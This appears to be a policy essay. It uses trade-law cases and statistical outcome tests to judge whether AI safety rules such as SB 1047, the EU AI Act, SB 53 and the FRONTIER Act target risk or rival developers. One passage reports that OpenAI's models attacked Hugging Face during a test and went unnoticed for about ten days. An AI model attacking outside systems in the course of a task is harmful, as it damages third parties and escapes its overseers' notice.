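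The United States argued that banning menthol could send many smokers with withdrawal symptoms to the health system and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes, which contain the same addictive nicotine. The more basic objection, in a passage reprinted in *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a trade law blog post, is that the law aimed to reduce youth smoking, and menthol, like the other flavourings that attract young people, masks the harshness of tobacco.

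The panel had rejected Indonesia's separate claim that the ban on clove cigarettes restricted trade more than necessary to reduce youth smoking, so the United States could have kept the ban if it had banned menthol as well. One can fairly argue that governments have to start somewhere and that banning a little-used product is better for health than banning none, but that does not explain why the United States started with the product that foreigners made and left the much more popular domestic one alone.

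Brazil had lost part of a case about retreaded tyres in 2007 for a similar reason. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new outer surface. A car tyre can usually be retreaded only once, so an imported retread becomes waste sooner than a new tyre. Discarded tyres collect rainwater in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, and they release toxic smoke when they burn. Brazil banned imports of retreads to reduce this waste, and the European Communities complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health. Brazil could have buried, burned or recycled more old tyres, but these methods were dangerous themselves or too expensive to deal with enough of the waste.

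Brazil still allowed retreads from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. The WTO panel accepted this exemption because few tyres came in under it. The Appellate Body ruled that the small number of tyres did not excuse the exemption, because a retread from Uruguay turns into waste just as a European one does, and the reason for admitting it had nothing to do with reducing waste.

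This standard is demanding, because Brazil failed it despite having a respectable reason for the exemption and not using it to favour its own companies. A second gap in the ban was harder to defend, because Brazilian firms had obtained court orders that let them import used tyres and retread them at home, which produced the same kind of waste and helped the local industry. Brazil could comply without giving up the ban by closing both gaps.

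### The questions judges share

The judges worked from different legal texts, but they kept returning to four questions:

- **Has anyone shown that the outsiders' product is dangerous?** Maine and France both relied on expert evidence of how the harm would occur. Maine's evidence was much less certain, but it still identified particular parasites and showed that they were less common in local fish.
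- **Does the rule treat equal dangers equally?** Maine admitted salmon and trout from other states but not baitfish. The difference was justified because only salmon and trout had a reliable inspection method. By contrast, the Supreme Court had struck down New Jersey's ban on waste from other states, since local waste used up the same landfill space.
- **Would a less restrictive measure work as well?** The alternative has to exist already and provide the protection the government is seeking. A second label on a box of apples did so, but an uninvented test for minnows did not.
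- **Do the exemptions serve the stated aim?** Baitfish could swim into Maine from New Hampshire, and Taylor's supporters on the appeals court thought this cast doubt on the ban. The Supreme Court replied, in effect, that a state may do its best even if it cannot stop everything. Brazil's gaps were different because the country's own institutions had created them.

A rule can be lawful without passing all four tests. Maryland's law survived although the majority never considered most of them. A court may apply the last three only after it has found some unequal effect. The order matters because almost every regulation has some exemption or imaginable alternative, so a judge who started by looking for one could condemn nearly any rule.

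### Purpose, effect and design

In two of the American cases, the evidence included something close to an admission of protectionism. North Carolina's agriculture commissioner said he would want the views of local apple producers before supporting an exemption for Washington, because they were "mainly responsible for this legislation being passed". Maine's wildlife department asked why the state should spend its money in Arkansas rather than at home, and suggested that a local bait industry might develop a lucrative export market.

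The Supreme Court based neither decision on these statements. In *Hunt* it said it did not need to find a protectionist motive, because the law's effects and the simple alternative were enough to decide the case. In *Maine v. Taylor* it noted that the department's remarks took up three sentences of a 2,000-word statement, written long after the legislature passed the ban in 1959. The department was also answering the argument that Maine could not produce enough bait for itself.

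*Hunt* therefore rests on effect. So does *Exxon*, where the majority looked at the flow of goods and Blackmun looked at which businesses would lose. The asbestos ruling on likeness also starts from market effects, since likeness depends on whether the products compete, and the cancer risk helps determine whether they do. Maine's law discriminated in its text, so the state had to defend the law's purpose and show that achieving it required a ban.

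In the clove ruling, the tribunal first considered the effect on Indonesian cigarettes, then whether the law's distinction between clove and menthol fit the aim of reducing youth smoking. In the tyre ruling, the tribunal compared the design of an exemption with the aim of the ban and set aside the size of the exemption's effect. The role of purpose varies even within trade law. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012), another post on the trade law blog, interprets the clove ruling to mean that a government cannot excuse a harmful effect under the GATT's own non-discrimination rule by pointing to its cause, and would have to use the list of exceptions instead.

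When purpose mattered in these cases, judges mainly measured the rest of the law against the government's stated purpose. None of the six rulings depended on finding out what legislators privately wanted, so anyone judging a company's proposal can also examine a great deal without first deciding whether the company is sincere.

### Where the comparison is weak

Both doctrines protect outsiders from governments. Judges are suspicious of burdens on outsiders partly because outsiders have little influence over the legislature that imposes them. In *Exxon*, Blackmun suggested that Maryland might never have passed its law if the state had had refineries whose owners could object. A company's domestic competitors have more influence because they can lobby against an AI rule or sign public letters, as supporters of open-weight models did in July 2026. Foreign developers have less say, so the comparison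 to outsiders fits them better.

The doctrines also apply to fewer laws than the questions do. The dormant Commerce Clause restrains states but not Congress, which can authorise states to discriminate. Only governments can bring complaints to the WTO. An American developer therefore could not use either doctrine to defeat a federal AI law by arguing that a rival wrote it for its own benefit.

Private businesses asked for some of the laws in these cases. Besides North Carolina's apple producers, an association representing almost 700 Maryland petrol dealers asked legislators to protect them from "an economic giant". The judges were reviewing finished laws and did not have to decide how much to trust those businesses. A legislator considering an AI company's proposal may have to decide how much to trust the company, especially if it also supplies the evidence of danger.

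AI regulators also often have weaker evidence of harm. International health bodies had recognised the type of asbestos in the French case as a cause of cancer since 1977, and the panel could consult experts about deaths from it. Even in Maine, where the effect on wild fish was uncertain, a scientist had found parasites in the seized shipment. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI models comes from simulated attacks and tests that developers run on their own products, and a new model can make the results outdated within months.

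*Maine v. Taylor* gives some support to regulators who act before the evidence is complete, but it does not approve every precaution against an uncertain danger. Maine could explain what might go wrong, why imported fish were more likely to cause it than local fish, and why inspection would not prevent it. A court can ask a regulator for those three explanations even when the regulator cannot yet measure the danger.

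## Which features of an AI rule show whether it is aimed at a risk or at a rival?

Legislators can ask questions like the judges' about an AI bill before it becomes law. The five tests below rely on the text of the rule and evidence about models. A company that knows the tests can try to evade each of them, and a rule aimed at a risk can still fail a test.

### Does the trigger name the danger?

A rule's trigger is the condition that makes the rule apply to a developer or a model. The trigger can be a danger, such as a model's ability to break into a company's network without human help. It can also be a stand-in for danger, such as the developer's nationality or decision to publish weights.

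In July 2026, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would use a model's nationality and openness as proxies for its risk. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei objected that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would keep businesses such as banks from using even harmless Chinese models, and it would not stop criminals from using dangerous ones. Amodei acknowledged that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal.

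A rule can use a proxy for risk in good faith. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law uses proxies all the time, so the quality of a proxy matters more than the fact that a rule uses one. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest judging a proxy partly by how closely it follows the risk and how hard it is to evade. They think a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of operations, does fairly well on both counts because models trained with more computing power are usually more capable.

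Ball and Ramakrishnan are more skeptical of compute thresholds. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that the bill almost certainly would not have covered, even though it could beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.

Regulators may need a rule to find out which models are dangerous, and a rule that names the danger directly doesn't help with that because it covers only models already known to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore cover developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing each year. Spending is also a stand-in for danger, but a spending threshold burdens the largest companies, the ones people usually suspect of writing rules for their own benefit. It could miss a small company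 that uses distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) to build a dangerous model cheaply.

A proposer can game this test by describing a stand-in as if it were a danger. A bill might cover "any model whose safeguards a user can remove", which sounds like a danger but applies to every open-weight model, including very weak ones. Or the proposer might choose one of the many tests of hacking ability on which its own models score low.

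Even a well-written trigger doesn't show that the danger is real, or that the duties in the rest of the bill would reduce it.

### Can a rival shed the burden by becoming safer?

Applying this test means working out what burden the rule would still place on a rival that took every sensible precaution. If a law requires tests of hacking ability and restricts only the models that score too high, an open developer can filter its training data so that its model scores low enough to publish. A ban on open weights would stop the same developer from publishing the model even after the filtering.

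Yandle's example, the American scrubber rule of the late 1970s, illustrates this well, although the usual account of it is incomplete. In 1971 the EPA limited new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTUs of energy. According to the economist Portney, in *How Not to Create a Job*, the agency chose this figure so that eastern stations could burn local high-sulphur coal and clean the smoke with scrubbers. The power companies found it cheaper to bring in low-sulphur coal from the west than to install scrubbers, which could account for $200 million of the cost of a $1 billion station.

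*Clean coal/dirty air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) described how an alliance of eastern mining interests and environmental groups changed the law. In 1977 Congress required new power stations to cut their emissions by a percentage of what the same coal would release untreated, so a station could no longer comply just by switching to cleaner coal.

A percentage requirement does not depend on how much sulphur the coal contained to begin with, which varies about tenfold across the United States. The Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, a summary of Ackerman and Hassler's research, gives the example of two stations whose scrubbers each remove 70% of the sulphur. One could release 3 pounds per million BTUs and the other 0.3. Without its scrubber, the cleaner station would release 1 pound, a third of what the dirtier one releases with a scrubber. The dirtier station would have been illegal under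 the 1.2-pound limit, which remained in force, but the percentage requirement on its own treated the two alike.

Ackerman and Hassler thought Congress should have lowered the limit and let each station choose how to meet it. The alliance made this impossible. Even a spokesman for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, complained that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market". Brady (1982), in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, explains that Ackerman and Hassler wanted Congress to set the ends and leave the means to the agency. The distinction between ends and means is also useful for AI. A law that limits how much help a model can give an attacker lets developers choose how to comply, unlike one that requires them to ban accounts.

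Smith and Randle, who had worked on the policy at the EPA, disputed this account in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*. They argued that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked a version the agency proposed in 1978 and then dropped. The final rule of 1979 let stations burning low-sulphur coal remove a smaller share of the sulphur, and it did not name any technology. They cited projections that the final rule would reduce national emissions in 1995 by 14% compared with the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region. They also thought the use of scrubbers was easier to enforce than the use of clean coal, because a company pays most of the cost of a scrubber whether or not it runs, while a company relying on clean coal can save money by quietly burning dirtier coal.

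This is a fair correction, because a cleaner station did carry a lighter burden under the final rule, though new stations still had to scrub all their coal. Portney used Congressional Budget Office figures to estimate the cost of that requirement. Under one alternative, a new eastern station could skip the scrubber if it persuaded another polluter in the same state to make an equivalent cut in emissions. The air would be just as clean, and electricity users would save about $3.4 billion a year by 2000. Portney divided these savings by the 10,603 mining jobs the existing rule would protect and got $320,000 per job per year, more than twelve times a miner's expected earnings.

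Smith and Randle argued that a lower limit would have cost about as much as the final rule. That does not contradict Portney, who compared the rule with a different alternative. The scrubber rule probably reduced a real danger, but it also made cleaner stations pay a lot to protect eastern coal.

The 1978 proposal also shows how to game this test. It set a floor, an emission rate below which no station had to go, so in principle very clean coal would need less treatment. According to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, written while the agency was still deciding, the floor was so low that practically all coal would have needed the full treatment. An AI bill could likewise include an exemption that is almost impossible to qualify for, such as one for any open model whose developer proves that nobody can misuse it.

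A rule may give rivals a workable way to escape its burden and still not be worth having, because the danger may be too small to regulate. A rule that gives them no such way may still be aimed at a risk, since some products can't be separated from the danger they create.

### A duty that open developers cannot meet

The invented law in the earlier example requires developers to cut off any user within a day of a warning, which Cedar can do only by giving up publication. Cedar's inability to cut anyone off may be what makes its model dangerous, although the law seems to be aimed at Cedar. The French asbestos ban was justified even though producers could not comply with it either.

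The best way to handle this case is probably to state the purpose of the cut-off duty, which is to keep attackers from getting dangerous help. Cedar can do this without a cut-off, by publishing only models that remain poor at attacks even after experts have retrained them to be harmful. The law could let developers either keep the power to cut off users or show that the worst version of the model falls below a set level of danger. Cedar could then publish its harmless models as before. It could not publish a model that failed the test, but that burden would depend on what the model can do.

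If the proposer rejects this second option, it should explain what danger would remain. It may have a good answer, such as that experts can't yet predict what attackers will get out of a model two years after release. If it can only repeat that Cedar has no way to cut off users, it is defending one safeguard without addressing the danger that safeguard was meant to reduce.

Weil and colleagues suggest that open systems could be generally exempt from restrictions of this kind. The government could restrict them only after showing that they materially increase the marginal risk in a specific category, that less onerous restrictions would be inadequate, and that the restriction is narrowly tailored. This standard seems right for a ban on publication, but it is too demanding for a requirement to test a model before publishing it. The test may be the only way to get the evidence, and nobody can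 take the weights back if the evidence comes after publication.

A restriction should also end when the reason for it does. Anthropic mentions its research with AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If such methods work, Cedar should be able to return with new test results and publish, without persuading the legislature to change the law.

### Is the proposer bound if it creates the same danger?

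A rule passes this test if it applies to the proposer's own products whenever they carry the danger it is meant to reduce.

In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and according to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI did not identify the problem for around ten days. A law that covered only published weights would not have applied to those models. If a closed developer justifies such a law by the danger of AI-powered hacking, it should be willing to extend the law to models it is still testing. Anthropic's stated position meets this standard, at least as written, because the company wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

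A proposer can disguise a rule aimed at a rival by requiring everyone to do something the proposer already does, or by writing an exemption that sounds like a safety feature. A bill might exempt "models whose use the developer continuously records", which would cover almost every closed model, whether or not anyone reads the records. Legislators can check for this by imagining that the proposer and its rival had swapped test results. If the bill would still exempt the proposer's model when it was the more dangerous one, the exemption protects the proposer.

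A rule proposed in good faith may not burden its proposer, because the proposer may not create the danger. When Cedar proposes that developers guard their unpublished weights more carefully, most of its own weights are exempt because they are already published and no longer need guarding. Applying the test therefore requires knowing who creates the danger, and a proposer doesn't fail it merely by being safer than its rivals.

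### Would a lighter measure do as well?

As in court, the lighter measure must already exist and protect about as well as the proposed rule. If such a measure exists and the proposer still insists on a heavier one, the extra burden needs an explanation other than the risk.

A legislator might start with the lightest measure for a capable open model and then consider stricter ones. The developer could publish its own test results, let an outside laboratory test the model, or delay the release for a few months while defenders fix their systems. A ban on publication would come last. The legislator can stop at the first measure that reduces the danger enough and ask the proposer why it wants a stricter one.

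Mandatory testing can also be too heavy. David Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and said that China would not accept the same constraints. A fairly simple remedy for the queues would be a legal deadline after which the developer could release the model even if testing was unfinished, although this makes it important to give the testers enough staff.

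Americans can download the weights of Chinese models whether or not the developers have tested them, so an American testing law would prevent less harm than its supporters might expect. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. A national law could still reduce the danger from models developed in the United States, but its supporters should count only that reduction as its benefit unless they can explain how the law would affect models developed elsewhere.

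Both sides can game this test. A proposer can define the aim so narrowly that only its preferred measure will achieve it. For example, if the aim is that nobody should ever use a capable model unobserved, only a ban on open weights will achieve it. Opponents can reject every measure by pointing to a better one that nobody has developed yet, much as Taylor did with the inspection of baitfish.

A rule that fails this test is clumsy, but it may not be aimed at anyone. Legislators work in a hurry and often copy what they know. It can also be hard to tell whether two measures protect equally well, particularly when one can't be reversed. For example, if a three-month delay is too short, nobody can extend it after the release.

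### Do people with no stake find the same danger?

The last test is whether evaluators who gain nothing from the rule find a similar danger using their own methods. The tests of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI are an example, since AISI sells no models and would not profit from restrictions on Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

A rule's proposer can skew the evidence by paying for the research, supplying the test or deciding which models the evaluators see. The evidence can also be skewed unintentionally, because anyone can download an open model and examine it thoroughly, but outsiders need permission to test a closed model without its safeguards. A legislator may therefore receive ten accurate studies of open models and one of closed models, and conclude that open models are more dangerous even if closed models are just as dangerous.

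People with no financial stake in a rule may have another kind of stake. The environmental groups in the scrubber dispute had no coal to sell, but Resources for the Future noted that they would welcome further obstacles to western coal mining. People can also agree about a danger and disagree about the remedy. Both sides in that dispute wanted less sulphur in the air, but Resources for the Future found the 1978 proposal considerably more expensive than the alternatives, for about the same reduction by 1995. Independent evidence that a model is dangerous is therefore a reason to act, but not necessarily to adopt the proposed rule.

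### A worked example

These tests can distinguish two rules that look the same under the cost-incidence test, as an example with invented figures shows. The proposer sells access to closed models, and rivals A and B publish their weights. Harm is in arbitrary units per year, and cost is in millions of dollars per year.

| | Proposer | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10 | 50 | 2 |
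| Cost of a testing rule | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Cost of an open-weight ban | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Testing cost per unit of harm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ban cost per unit of harm | 0 | 1.2 | 15 |

The rivals bear 16 million of the 19 million that testing costs, or 84%, and all 90 million that the ban costs. Someone who looked only at who bears the cost would suspect that both rules are aimed at rivals.

The cost of the testing rule is roughly proportional to the harm each developer creates. The proposer and A pay the same amount per unit of harm, and A pays five times as much in total only because it creates five times the harm. B pays a somewhat higher rate. The cost of the ban depends on openness, so B pays 15 per unit of harm and the proposer pays nothing, even though the proposer creates five times as much harm as B.

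### Harm carried and harm prevented

This calculation has a serious flaw, because it ignores whether a law prevents any harm. Suppose a law requires every developer to file a long report that nobody will read, which prevents no harm but costs the proposer 3, A 15 and B 0.6. Each company pays exactly 0.3 per unit of harm, so the law looks even fairer than the testing rule.

The cost should therefore be divided by the harm the rule prevents. Suppose testing leads the companies to fix or hold back some dangerous models, while the ban prevents only part of the harm from A and B because attackers can switch to other existing open models.

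| | Proposer | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that testing prevents | 4 | 30 | 0.1 |
| Testing cost per unit prevented | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harm that the ban prevents | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Ban cost per unit prevented | – | 2 | 30 |

Testing now looks like a good rule for A, since it prevents as much harm as the ban at a quarter of the cost. It looks like a bad rule for B, which pays 10 per unit of harm prevented. This was hard to see in the earlier calculation because B's rate of 0.5 seemed close to everyone else's.

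Different assumptions can also favour a restriction that falls entirely on a rival. Suppose A runs the tests but ignores most of the results and publishes anyway, so that testing prevents only 5 units of its harm. Testing costs A $3 million per unit prevented, compared with $2 million for the ban. If preventing a unit of harm is worth $4 million, banning A's models gives a net benefit of $60 million, and testing gives only $5 million. A legislator could reasonably restrict A's models even though A would pay the entire cost. Extending the ban to B would still not be worthwhile, because it would cost $30 million per unit prevented.

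In the scrubber dispute, Smith and Randle cite estimates that scrubbing cost about $333 for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed from typical high-sulphur midwestern coal, and about $1,500 to $2,000 a ton for a very low-sulphur coal, depending on the kind of scrubber. They used these figures to defend scrubbing against a rival method, and noted that the figures overstate the cost at new stations. Even so, stations that had already reduced the danger by burning low-sulphur coal paid roughly five times as much for each further ton.

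A rule can even cause more harm than it prevents. Mishcon de Reya points out that Hugging Face's defenders were working with commercial models whose safeguards limited the hacking skills they needed. Taking open models away from people in that position would do some damage, which the rule's supporters should subtract from the harm it prevents.

### What averages hide

Researchers who study discrimination have long faced a similar problem. If police search black drivers more often than white drivers, this might show bias, or the two groups might differ in how often they carry drugs or weapons. Comparing search rates doesn't account for possible differences in risk, and neither does comparing how much each company pays under an AI rule.

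In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares how often decisions about each group succeed. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police are probably searching black drivers on weaker evidence. The equivalent test for an AI rule compares how much harm each dollar of burden prevents at each company. If a dollar prevents much less harm at rivals than at the company that proposed the rule, the rule may be applying a lower standard for burdening rivals.

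But this comparison can also mislead. Simoiu and colleagues give the example of police who search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The police search only the riskier drivers in each group, so 75% of searches of white drivers succeed but only 50% of searches of black drivers do. The outcome test suggests bias against black drivers, even though the police apply the same standard to everyone. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the success rate is an average over everyone searched, while bias depends on how likely a driver must be to have contraband before the police will search them.

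Averages can hide bias as well. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. Using a statistical model, Simoiu and colleagues estimated that police searched black drivers once the chance of finding contraband reached about 6%, but white drivers only once it reached about 9%. They could not be certain that the model was right, but it agreed with other evidence, including that police searched black drivers at a higher rate.

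The same thing can happen within a single company. Suppose rival A has ten models and the ban costs it 6 for each. The ban prevents 30 units of harm, 27 from one model and 3 from the other nine combined. The average cost per unit of harm prevented is 2, but it is about 0.2 for the dangerous model and 18 for the other nine. A proposer who wants all ten models off the market has a strong incentive to quote the average.

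Legislators should therefore compare the least dangerous model a rule would restrict with the most dangerous one it would leave alone. If the restricted model is a rival's and is clearly safer than an unrestricted model of the proposer's, the rule restricts the rival at a lower level of risk, whatever the average risk of each company's models. *Marginal outcome tests* in research on discrimination work similarly. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* explains that these tests compare people who were borderline cases for the decision-maker.

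Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, found a simpler way to reduce the errors. They proved, under one assumption, that if the police search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, the police must be applying a lower standard to that group. The assumption is roughly that it is equally hard to tell risky people from safe ones in both groups. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, because outsiders can examine open models much more closely than closed ones.

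There are other reasons to use the reasoning without the statistics. Gaebler and Goel had 2.8 million police stops to analyse, while regulators have a small number of highly capable models and mostly have to estimate harms that have not happened yet. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, showed that outcome tests are logically invalid under a more flexible model, in which decisions depend less tightly on the outcome the researchers measure. Legislators' decisions are often like this. For example, they may accept more danger from an open model because it helps researchers and small businesses. A difference in how much risk they accept is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and there may be a good one.

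### Who supplies the estimates?

All these calculations depend on estimates of harm, which the proposer may have supplied. If independent evaluators estimated that the ban would prevent 3 units of harm at A, not 30, it would cost 20 per unit prevented. A company that wants to restrict A therefore has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous A is.

The proposer's estimate of its own harm matters just as much. If the true figure is 100 rather than 10, an open-weight ban does not cover the largest source of danger. This may also be the hardest figure to check, because the proposer controls access to its models and to the records of how people use them. Mishcon de Reya says AI companies should not set testing thresholds on their own. The same should apply to the estimates behind those thresholds.

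Legislators can still learn from poor estimates by varying them and checking which conclusions change. Suppose the ban would prevent five times as much harm at B as estimated. It would still cost B $6 million per unit of harm prevented, more than the $4 million that preventing a unit is worth, so it would remain a bad rule for B. The case for banning A's models is more sensitive to error. That ban costs an estimated $2 million per unit, so it would not be justified if the estimate of harm prevented were more than twice the true amount. A legislator with limited time and money should therefore pay for an independent test of A's models first.

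### Small firms and fixed costs

B paid more per unit of harm than the others under the testing rule, but there may be an innocent reason. Suppose tests cost $0.3 million per unit of harm, because more dangerous models need more thorough examination, with a minimum of $1 million. B's harm is low enough that it pays the minimum. If B earns $5 million a year, testing takes a fifth of its revenue, while the proposer might hardly notice its own $3 million bill.

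The minimum cost hurts B, though that doesn't show that anyone designed the rule to do so. It also prevents very little harm, so a good rule would avoid it. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but says that setting the thresholds correctly is a separate matter.

Weil and colleagues describe several ways to lighten the burden. A law could exempt some developers completely, or require small ones to report on their models without running every evaluation. It could also lift some duties for a model that, after months of use, has not materially contributed to the risk.

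An exemption based only on size would create a new gap, because a small company can adapt a powerful open model for little money, and the result may be as dangerous as anything a large company makes. The exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do, and B should lose it if B releases a much more capable model. In the example, exempting B from testing saves it $1 million and gives up 0.1 units of harm prevention, worth $400,000. A proposer that objects to the exemption should be able to say which capabilities of B's models make the lost prevention worth more than that.

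## Do existing laws and bills place the burden where the risk is?

Legislators in California, New York, Brussels and Washington all started with a compute threshold to decide which AI developers a safety law should burden, and most added a second test based on money. The five texts in the table differ in what they require of developers who publish weights and in how easily smaller developers can avoid being covered, but none of them bans open-weight models.

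| Text | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties | Hardest part for an open developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (final version) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Every developer of a covered model | Answering for cheaply modified copies | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Act, European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Reducing risk and tracking incidents after release | These duties began in August 2025 |
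| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nothing specific to openness | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nothing specific to openness | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Over 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Obeying an emergency order after release | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

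### SB 1047 and the duty to shut a model down

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. The developer also had to write a safety protocol. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* reprints some of the requirements for this protocol, which had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and how its tests accounted for later modifications that might produce hazardous abilities.

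An early definition of full shutdown covered all copies of the model and everything derived from it, without clearly limiting this to computers the developer controlled. This put open developers in Cedar's position, since they cannot switch off a stranger's copy. Critics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the duty would discourage companies from releasing weights. They also objected that a developer might be held responsible for what strangers did to its model.

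The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that addressed part of this. The final version limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives the developer still controlled. It also shifted responsibility to any company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, by treating that company as the developer of a new covered model.

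Below that point, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer remained responsible for the most worrying kind of modification. But an open developer could have met this duty by showing that its model was harmless even after hostile retraining, much as OpenAI later tried to show for gpt-oss. The first version had burdened developers for publishing at all, but the final one did so mainly when what they published was dangerous.

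Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold.

### Why the European exemption stops at systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights, together with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption is sensible because anyone building on an open model can examine it directly.

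The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. Kimi K3's licence, which makes some businesses seek a separate agreement, would probably not qualify.

The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble says openness is not then a sufficient reason to exempt the developer. Publishing the weights reveals much about how a model works but doesn't stop anyone from using it in an attack. The preamble adds that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release, which is a reason to impose the duties earlier.

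The developer must then test the model, including adversarially, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer that releases its weights openly can do most of this before release, but it will find incidents harder to track because it has to rely on what users tell it. Under the code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to comply, the security duty ends once the weights are public.

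Reducing the risk is likely to be the main obstacle for open developers, because a developer whose model is still too dangerous after training may have to keep the weights private. That burden is heavier than a closed developer's, but it results from the model's abilities and from the developer's loss of control over the model once the weights are released.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, so a dangerous model can be covered even if it was trained efficiently. A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk.

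### California and New York settle for disclosure

SB 53 drops the shutdown duty. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer that releases its weights openly can do all of this, and the framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights.

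The act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers above the revenue line. Smaller developers must report by law, but the act does not fine them if they fail to.

New York's legislature first passed a broader RAISE Act in June 2025. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, so it would have reached some developers who copied dangerous abilities cheaply. The state then rewrote the act to follow California's law closely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the act still differs from California's in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Illinois passed a similar bill in 2026, SB 315, which adds outside audits for large developers.

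The state laws are weaker on stolen weights. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that their definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm. A company might have no duty to report a theft until the thief had hurt somebody, although defenders would benefit most from an earlier report.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. The law therefore cost Anthropic little, so its support is only modest evidence that it was sincere. But the revenue threshold spares smaller competitors, which a company trying to raise their costs would be unlikely to support. Anthropic defended this exemption by saying that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

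### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace these state rules with a national one. It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier adds duties to those below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report before or when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to the weights counts even if nobody has been hurt.
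- **Large frontier developers** also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They must publish and follow a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

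The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Only the very largest companies need the verification organisation's assessment, but federal regulations would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an earlier draft, released in June, excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less but required independent verification for all large developers. The July bill therefore covers more of the smaller developers but requires verification for fewer of the large ones.

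The bill is fairly even-handed about open weights. It gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that publishes the weights of an existing closed model may have to issue a new report. Its security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, as California's does.

However, the report only has to include risk assessments that the developer made under its framework, and a developer below the large tier doesn't need a framework. Such a developer could publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and have to report very little about the danger. The bill also wouldn't require it to protect the weights before publication.

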